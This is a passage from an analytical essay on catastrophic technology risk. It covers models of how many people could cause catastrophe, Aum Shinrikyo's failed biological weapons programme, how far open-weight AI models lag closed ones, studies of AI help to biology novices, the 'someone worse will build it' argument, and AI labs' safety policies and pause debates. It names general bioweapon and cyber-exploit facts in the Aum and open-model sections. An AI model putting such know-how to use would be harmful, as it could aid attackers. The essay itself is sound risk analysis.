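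| 180 | 1 in 10 million | 39,000 years |
| 180,000, one of them certain to act | any | 0 |

In the second row, a moral improvement halves everyone's *P*, which doubles the median. In the third, the capability spreads, which doubles *E* and cancels the gain. In the last row, one capable person has learned the technique in order to use it. Sotos points out that the median then drops to zero, however harmless everyone else is.

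An improvement in morals also adds less time if *E* keeps growing. In Sotos's formula, a median of T years with a constant *E* becomes ln(1 + rT)/r if *E* grows at a rate r. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the 39 years in the first row fall to about 29. Halving *P* raises that to 47, a gain of 18 years instead of the 39 gained with a constant *E*. If *E* doubles every two years, the median is under eight years and halving *P* adds less than two.

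Halving *P* looks more useful here than halving the residual did in Bostrom's estimate. The yearly risk in the first row is only 1.8 per cent, and when a risk is that small, halving *P* roughly halves it, as with the virus laboratories. Bostrom was imagining a tool already within reach of thousands of people who want to use it, and halving their number would hardly help. Moral persuasion is therefore most useful while the total danger is still low.

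### What the formula leaves out

The figure of 39 years is of very little use as a forecast because it depends on *P*, and there is no good way to choose a value for *P*. The median is about four years if *P* is one in a million and nearly 4,000 years if it is one in a billion.

The estimate of *E* is also doubtful, because publishing papers doesn't show that someone could build such a weapon. Someone with five papers may have run the statistics or looked after the mice. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people actually engineer organisms, and his definition counts an entity only if it can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it widely enough to end civilisation. If one author in a thousand qualified, the median would be the 39,000 years in the table. Sotos would presumably reply that these authors already have much of the necessary skill, so a single new technique could quickly make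 many of them capable. He imagines hospitals that employ a million people to write individual genetic treatments and package them in viruses. Keeping the risk below 1 per cent over ten years would then require a *P* of less than one in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible, given human nature.

People also do not act independently. Scientists work in teams, and their colleagues may notice when something is wrong. If a project needs five people, the 180,000 authors make at most 36,000 separate teams, and any of a team's five members might back out. Imitation, however, would raise the risk. Bostrom expects that one attack would give many more people the idea. Sotos ignores this because his model never has a second attack, but a failed or partial attack would leave many people alive to copy it.

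Defence may matter more than any of this, because *E* depends on the balance between attack and defence. Vaccinating people in advance against a particular germ immediately removes from *E* everyone who was relying on that germ, which teaching ethics could not do. Sotos accepts this and wants defensive research to keep pace with new treatments, but he doubts that *E* would stay at zero. Each new method of attack may need its own defence. Unless people are already vaccinated, somebody also has to detect the outbreak, identify the germ, and develop, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold, and governments have to decide in time to use it.

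These objections leave the comparison between morals and diffusion intact, because *E* and *P* affect the median only through their product. A course that halved *P* would therefore change the median as much as a law that halved *E*. But biotechnology might conceivably multiply *E* by 90,000, from two to 180,000, whereas the class on meat ethics cut the share of students' purchases that contained meat by only about a seventh.

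### A rich cult that failed

In the 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that had money and scientists and wanted to bring on the end of the world, tried to make biological weapons. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first claimed that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it. After the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes, he decided to hasten the apocalypse.

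The most detailed account of the cult's weapons is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known. It produced an estimated 450 tonnes of yellow liquid, which had no effect on mice. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. In 1990 the cult sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, and nobody noticed.

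Aum Shinrikyo turned to anthrax in 1992, and by 1993 it was spraying tonnes of slurry from a roof in a residential neighbourhood. Some birds and pets may have died, but apparently no people did. The group's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. The cult probably never had a harmful strain of either bacterium, and its production and spraying equipment was crude. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to write down. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", Danzig said when the study came out, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought chemistry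 was more like following a recipe. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it on several occasions, including the 1995 Tokyo subway attack.

Aum is strong evidence for step 3. Ethics classes would not have stopped Asahara, and his inner circle lost their inhibitions gradually, as each crime made the next one easier and made leaving more dangerous. The case also weakens the hope that members of a large secret project will report it. Only about a dozen people personally carried out the crimes, and many of the weapons plants' staff probably did not know what the plants were for. When one disillusioned member tried to leave in 1989, the cult killed him. Neighbours complained about the smell from the anthrax building, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

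The case counts against step 4. In Sotos's terms, Asahara's *P* was close to 1, but he never belonged in *E*, although his cult had far more money than most fanatics will ever have. The record since then is also reassuring. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after Aum, several senior public figures and political scientists in the United States forecast a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. The forecast had still not come true by the time of the review, nearly 25 years later.

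Bleek draws a more cautious conclusion. He attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and he warns that later groups may be less inept. The cult also kept trying after each failure. Aum sent members to Serbia to look for plans of an earthquake machine, and it would be rash to rely on every future group being as careless. Aum's bungling and the need for practical skill protected Tokyo, so it matters a great deal whether new technology can supply that skill.

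### AI models that anyone can download

Diffusion is easiest to measure in AI. The most capable models are closed, so users reach them through the developer, who can refuse requests and ban accounts. Other models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the numbers that make the model work and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot take these copies back, and users can remove the safeguards.

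Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It measured each day's lag from the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average was six months on a stricter test, which counted an open model as having caught up only if its estimated score was higher than the closed model's. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months, so the closed developers had slightly extended their lead.

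Other measurements differ, partly because they test different things.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | about 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
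| Raschka, December 2026 | Two recent models | 93 and 177 days |

The UK AI Security Institute's earlier figure for the cyber lag was six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The last row comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and its two models are the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the shorter lag, and Amazon's Ergo. All these figures may be somewhat too low. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers of open models tune them to tests they can see. The figures may also be too low because closed developers don't release some of their strongest models.

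Open models lag the frontier by only months on every measure. The Soviet Union took four years to follow the United States with an atomic bomb, even with the help of spies. The best open models need expensive machines, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

People have also begun to rely on open models for serious work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls the summer of 2026 a breakout period. It says that nobody used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work when it drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Lower prices are one reason people use open models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026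 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a common index and cost 60 per cent as much.

The same models are useful to attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals who couldn't have found the flaws themselves can afford attacks at that price.

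The UK's AI Security Institute describes the open release of a model with dangerous capabilities as a persistent and irreversible risk, and the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before everyone else gets similar tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers the disagreement over whether attackers or defenders gain more. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that used an open model to help defend itself against a break-in. He says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, finds this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

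Still, someone who owns a downloaded model does not count towards Sotos's *E*, the number of actors able to end civilisation. The ability to attack a browser is not enough to do that, and making a pathogen takes physical work in a laboratory as well as instructions.

### What novices can do with AI's help

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether AI can make up for a lack of biological training, with quite different results. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps of virus work. Some could use AI models, and the others could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so AI may still provide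 a modest benefit.

Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat the experts on most of the tests that had expert scores.

The studies fit what happened to Aum. AI can already supply much of the written knowledge, but in 2025 it supplied little of the hands-on skill that Danzig described. These findings are good reason to doubt that *E* had suddenly jumped, but they are less reassuring about later years because the trial used models from mid-2025 and much stronger ones have since appeared. A model that uses a camera to correct a beginner's technique might overcome the limits of written answers, as might a commercial laboratory that does the manual work to order. The trial also recruited ordinary novices for only a few weeks, and a cult can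 keep trying for years.

### Well-behaved systems and dangerous knowledge

Developers usually try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse harmful requests and, more generally, to do what responsible people want. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that this does not remove the main danger. Deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it, and the two are hard to separate. A highly capable AI would speed up that understanding. If a group like Aum owned a perfectly obedient one, it could cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of the AI. Nielsen therefore thinks the important question is how much power a system gives to its user or to itself.

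A well-behaved AI system would refuse to help Asahara, and while only a few companies have systems this capable, their refusals keep *E* down. But this protection is a weakest-link good, so it lasts only until somebody releases an equally capable system without the refusals, which at present takes months. Refusals also don't prevent the misuse of knowledge that is already public. If a scrupulous AI working for a scrupulous cancer laboratory discovers a cheap way to alter viruses, and the laboratory publishes it, someone who wants to misuse the method can read the paper without asking the AI anything.

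Nielsen's argument depends on there being a "recipe for ruin" to find, a simple and inexpensive procedure that an ordinary person or small group could use to do catastrophic damage. He knows of none, but he thinks people will probably discover one eventually under present institutions, and that very capable AI would speed this up. He admits that this view rests largely on intuition, and suspects that people trained in physics or chemistry have a feeling, which economists tend to lack, for how much power is hidden in matter. He adds that the evidence may stay thin because anyone who could describe such a recipe convincingly ought to hesitate before doing so. That is sensible advice, but it leaves sceptics with nothing to examine, so they may fairly remain unpersuaded.

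The argument would also be weaker if well-behaved systems were better at protecting people than other systems were at harming them. Nielsen allows for something like this, because he thinks that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on the laws of nature, the order in which people invent things, and the state of the world at the time. For example, a germ that would kill most of one population may not harm another that is already immune.

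## The argument that someone worse will build it anyway

A laboratory that expects careless rivals to build a dangerous technology may see little point in holding back. If it drops the project, it loses money, skilled staff and influence, and the public is no safer when a rival finishes the work. Irresponsible actors can therefore weaken restraint before they build anything, because expecting them to build gives even people who accept precaution a reason to go ahead.

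The argument that someone worse will build it anyway is called the replaceability argument. Computer science graduates used it to explain why they applied for jobs that troubled them, and heads of companies and governments use it to defend much larger projects.

1. If a careful actor does not build the technology, someone else will.
2. The other builder will be at least as dangerous, and perhaps more so.
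3. If the careful actor does build it, the other builder will not.
4. So the world is no safer if the careful actor abstains, and may be less safe.
5. An act is wrong only if it leaves the world worse off than it would otherwise have been.
6. So the careful actor does nothing wrong by building, and may even have a duty to build.

People who use the argument usually mention a careless rival but seldom explain why their own work would keep that rival out, although the conclusion depends on it. Philosophers have mostly disputed a separate principle, that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse.

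### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, but George opposes such weapons. The colleague is not keen on them either, but points out that the research will continue without George. If George refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the work along faster.

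Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, so they would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that they would also find the answer obvious. George's opposition to these weapons is a commitment he has built his life around, and utilitarianism requires him to drop it because someone more zealous would otherwise take the job. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do because we refused.

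Williams thought integrity could be outweighed. In a companion example, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it. The integrity reply therefore gets weaker as the stakes rise. If George's refusal would lead to a worse epidemic, the people at risk have little reason to value his clean conscience above their lives.

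Jonathan Glover, another English philosopher, took up the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He had more sympathy than Williams for judging acts by their results, but thought that people calculate the results badly. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later begin to have moral doubts, so each instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice one missing bean, and each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it.

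That answers someone who claims their contribution is too small to matter. It does not fully answer George's colleague, who argues that another chemist would do George's share. In response to this argument, Glover looked at the side effects that the excuse leaves out. A refusal may encourage other people to refuse, and someone who takes a bad job may gradually stop minding it.

Other philosophers have argued that people can share the blame for a harm even if they made no difference to it. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discussed the air crews who firebombed Dresden in 1945, when the city would have burned just as badly without any one of them. He argued that people who knowingly take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does. Derek Parfit made a related point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) about two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when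 either bullet alone would have killed. Neither made the victim worse off, because the other's bullet would have been fatal anyway, but together they committed a murder. Two laboratories are in much the same position if each builds a technology because the other would have built it.

These are good reasons not to excuse the people involved, and may persuade some of them to abstain. But a government can't use them to judge whether the public is safer when conscientious people abstain, because that depends on what everyone else then does.

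### When abstaining is safer

Suppose a careful builder has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a reckless one has a 20 per cent chance. Let q be the chance that a reckless builder goes ahead if the careful one abstains. The risk from abstaining is then 0.20 × q.

If the careful builder builds first and displaces the reckless one, the risk is 5 per cent. If the careful builder abstains, the risk is 20 per cent multiplied by q, the chance that a reckless rival builds instead. Abstaining is therefore safer only if q is below 25 per cent. On these numbers, a careful builder who thinks a reckless rival is as likely as not to appear should build.

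If building displaces nobody, the reckless builder is as likely to go ahead as before, and the careful builder's risk comes on top:

1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.20q) = 0.05 + 0.19q

This is greater than 0.20q for any q, so building always adds risk. Even if a reckless rival is certain to build, a careful builder who joins in raises the total risk from 20 to 24 per cent.

Most real cases probably fall in between. The last column of the table shows how likely the careful builder must be to displace the reckless one for building to be the safer choice.

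| Chance that a reckless rival builds (q) | Risk if the careful builder abstains | Risk if it builds and displaces the rival | Risk if it builds and displaces nobody | Chance of displacement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 6.9% | no chance is high enough |
| 25% | 5% | 5% | 9.8% | 100%, to break even |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | above 47% |
| 100% | 20% | 5% | 24% | above 21% |

In Williams's example, whoever takes the post keeps someone else out, because only one chemist can hold it. This makes the argument look stronger than it usually is. A laboratory that carefully makes a dangerous virus does not prevent a careless laboratory from making the same one, and may help it by publishing. Even if a careful builder displaces one of ten reckless builders, the other nine remain. The argument is therefore weakest where the least careful actor decides the outcome. It is stronger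 where the first builder takes the whole market or becomes powerful enough to stop the others.

A careful builder who displaces no one may still do some good by making a reckless rival safer. If the rival is certain to build, and the careful builder's methods and example cut the rival's risk from 20 to 10 per cent, the combined risk from both builders is 14.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the careful builder abstains. This argument is separate from the one about displacement and needs its own evidence. Anyone who uses it should also explain why the same methods could not be developed and published without building the dangerous technology.

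The value of q also depends on the period. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture says that people will eventually develop every important basic capability if research continues, which would put q near 100 per cent in the long run. But a reckless builder who is nearly certain to appear within a century may be unlikely to appear within two years, which might be enough time to prepare a defence.

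### How a race makes careful builders less careful

The example also treats the careful builder's 5 per cent as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition changes that figure.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only one can win. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and regards a rival's safe victory as no better than disaster if e is 1.

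Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. It will therefore try to overtake if s is greater than Δ/e, and to prevent this the leader chooses

s = Δ/e

or full safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and there is a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the enmity rises to 1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3 and the chance of disaster becomes 70 per cent. The leader would have chosen full safety if it had been alone, and nobody in the model wants a disaster.

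Adding teams raises the chance of disaster, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer behind the leader. When enmity is 1 and each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 80 per cent with four. Knowing how skilled the teams are can also raise the risk. If two teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent, because a team that does not know how close its rival is has less reason to cut its safety to the minimum.

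The percentages mean little, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or how much a given precaution slows a team down. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas a company whose customers want reliable products may gain from some kinds of safety work. But it still shows a weakness in the replaceability argument. If competition raises the careful builder's risk from 5 to 10 per cent, abstaining is safer whenever q is below 50 per cent, instead of 25, even assuming the careful builder displaces the reckless one completely.

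### Why volunteers stop cooperating

In laboratory experiments with money, people quickly withdraw their restraint when others do not match it. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 units of money and could put any amount of it into a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost the contributor a net 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each student ended up with 32 units. If one student kept everything while the other three contributed everything, that student got 44 and the others got 24 each.

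The students played six rounds like this, with new partners every time. By the last round about 59 per cent of them contributed nothing, and 76 per cent contributed 5 units or less.

The students also played six rounds in which, after seeing the contributions, they could pay to punish one another. Each unit a student spent took three from the person punished. Since nobody met the same partner again, a student who punished someone could not profit from that person's better behaviour later. Many punished others anyway, and contributions rose. In the last of these rounds, 39 per cent of students contributed everything and 78 per cent contributed at least 15 units.

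Contributions probably decay without punishment partly because many people cooperate only if others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more, and just under a third gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. A minority of free riders can therefore reduce the contributions of people who started out willing to cooperate.

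This supports the idea that irresponsible actors weaken everyone else's restraint and that a penalty can restore it, but it applies less directly to dangerous technologies. The experiment's common project added up everyone's contributions, so it succeeded when 78 per cent contributed generously. If a single builder can cause the harm, the other 22 per cent might be enough to cause a disaster. The students could also see who had contributed what, which is rarely possible with secret research. People do not always punish the right person. When Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran similar experiments with students in 16 cities, participants in some cities often punished generous contributors as well.

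### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risk. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic argues in the introduction to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world might become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now lists what Anthropic will do regardless of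 its competitors separately from more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following unilaterally.

Anthropic's reasoning differs in one respect from the replaceability argument above. The company claimed that it can make the industry safer by staying at the front, not that its own models keep anyone else from building, so its case depends mostly on influence.

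There is some evidence that Anthropic's policy influenced others. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing the change that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks. However, Anthropic also conceded that the policy had failed to create much agreement about the risks and that governments had moved slowly. It is hard to tell how much of the influence came from having leading models and how much from publishing a good policy first.

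Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to rivals' recklessness, which was that a company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards by itself. One security standard, meant to keep out the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to a report by the research organisation RAND. This is a good reason not to promise the safeguard, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, since a company that cannot protect a model can still decline to train it.

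An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic will still delay. The table summarises the current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
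| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific commitment |

The commitments to delay apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. They also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. In the last row, which describes the race people worry about, a single reckless competitor releases Anthropic from any duty to delay. The wording has softened since February, though. In the latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision to go ahead largely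 because rivals' systems are risky anyway.

Supporters of the change say the old promise was never as firm as it sounded. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund trace this warning through the earlier versions. The first allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

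Williams and Freund also argue that the old rules gave Anthropic a motive to deceive itself. Crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to announce that a model had crossed one. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave a promise in place that one will not follow. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on overall risk, including risk from some models it uses only internally. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

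Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was rather negative, also give the critics' case. They believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and possibly regulation, but a report admitting high risk will not cause the same reaction. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding. Companies that copied the first policy may copy the retreat without adding the new reports. Those reports also still rely largely on Anthropic's judgement of itself.

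Anthropic wanted to change the rules before they became unworkable, which is more honest than abandoning them during a crisis. But it gave up the promise before the situation meant to justify doing so had occurred, and even a promise that a company would eventually break can restrain it and reassure its rivals until then. The old policy began with strong future safeguards that Anthropic could relax if competitors were careless, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the new approach and waited for evidence about the others, none would strengthen its safeguards first.

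### OpenAI's earlier clause

OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, in April 2025. The revision allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must remain more protective than the other developer.

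This is narrower than Anthropic's change in one way, because OpenAI has to wait for a rival to release something, whereas Anthropic acted on a forecast. OpenAI must also remain more careful than the careless rival, though that requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. A third developer could then relax its safeguards until it was only slightly more careful than OpenAI, and so on.

The test of overall risk has the same flaw as the bandits' reasoning. Suppose ten developers relax their safeguards and each adds half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each could call its own addition not meaningful, but together they have added about five points. A company that took Glover's principle seriously would ask what happens if every developer uses the clause.

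### The call for a coordinated slowdown

If careful companies build because rivals would otherwise get ahead, they should be willing to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive proposed this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a recent break-in by a swarm of OpenAI's agents could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. He now believed that even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

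He set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter because companies, like the students in the experiment, are more likely to keep cooperating if they can see others cooperating.

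The second step is legally risky, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies need not wait for an exemption or a law before starting.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that four subscribers to AI services had sued the companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. The subscribers argued that the leaders' public statements of agreement on 12 September amounted to an illegal deal that would reduce the value of the services they pay for. They also presented the July statement, in which AI employees had asked the government to support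 an international effort, as an early stage of the coordination.

The plaintiffs objected to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-making companies controlled its safety. The worry is reasonable, since companies could use safety as a pretext for a cartel. But if the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies can't agree to slow down together unless the government steps in, even though they say that slowing down alone is useless and that joint restraint might work.

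The government showed little interest in doing so. Huamani reports that President Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' findings. The accord said that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding", which makes it a form of ethical teaching. Basu (2026) summed up its terms for Axios, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating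 ambition*, as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Critics also questioned the motives for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A company in the lead has an interest in everyone slowing down together. That is a good reason to let someone else set the limits, but it does not make the proposal wrong, because the leader also has the most to lose from pausing alone.

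At the end of November, Anthropic went further on its own and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price proves little, but investors evidently did not treat the pause as a disaster for the company. The pause is also much more limited than the one Anthropic stopped promising in February, because it applies only to releasing models. A company that keeps improving a model internally gives up some revenue without necessarily losing its lead.

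### How the argument can create the race it cites

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that accompanied the release pause, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because employees and customers prefer companies that have them. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

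Critics say the main defect of the replaceability argument is that people who build because others will build give those others the same reason to build. In May 2015 Altman wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Several of its senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to build AI more safely, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. The field had one clear leader in 2015 and now has several close competitors. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous.

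Their model also suggests how talk about rivals can do damage. Someone who insists that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe encourages colleagues to feel more enmity, e, and the leader's safety level falls as e rises. The fear may be justified, and e should be high when a rival would use AI to impose a dictatorship. But people in a race often overestimate their opponents. The Allied physicists feared a German atomic bomb, although the German army had decided in 1942 that its scientists could not produce one in time to affect the war.

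The earlier arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a reckless builder has a 60 per cent chance of going ahead if the careful builder abstains, and that the careful builder has a 60 per cent chance of displacing it. Abstaining then carries a 12 per cent risk and building about 9.6 per cent, so the careful builder should build. Now suppose that the careful builder's success attracts investors and alarms foreign governments, so that a reckless builder is certain to try. The risk from building rises to 12.6 per cent, so abstaining would have been better.

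Defenders can reply that other companies would have built powerful AI anyway, only later and with less attention to safety. Nobody can test this by rerunning the past decade without OpenAI or Anthropic. Other companies adopted Anthropic's first policy, which is evidence that a careful competitor can improve the rest. But the crowded field is evidence that it can also speed them up. Mowshowitz, a critic who follows the industry closely, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without trying to argue for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

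The argument is convenient for people who want to build, so it is fair to ask them for evidence. They should be able to name the worse builder, estimate when that builder would succeed, and explain how going first would stop it or make it act more responsibly. "China" or "someone" is too vague, because no one can check whether an unspecified rival exists or has been displaced.

One can also check whether the builder supports rules that would bind everyone. A company that builds only because its rivals would build should want a law that stops them all, including itself. Williams and Freund wrote in March that Anthropic's own logic required it to campaign harder for regulation than it was. Amodei's November essay does outline a possible law, with compulsory risk assessments, independent evaluators working inside the companies and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Because an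 American law would not reach every foreign developer, he also wants an agreement with China, and others have proposed a full treaty.

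## Voluntary restraint in practice

A law or treaty covering every AI developer would take years to negotiate, if governments could agree on one at all. Until such rules exist, people who fear a technology can ask those able to build it to hold back. Scientists have tried this repeatedly since 1939, sometimes with more success than one would expect when a single careless actor could undo everyone else's restraint.

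### Szilard and Joliot-Curie

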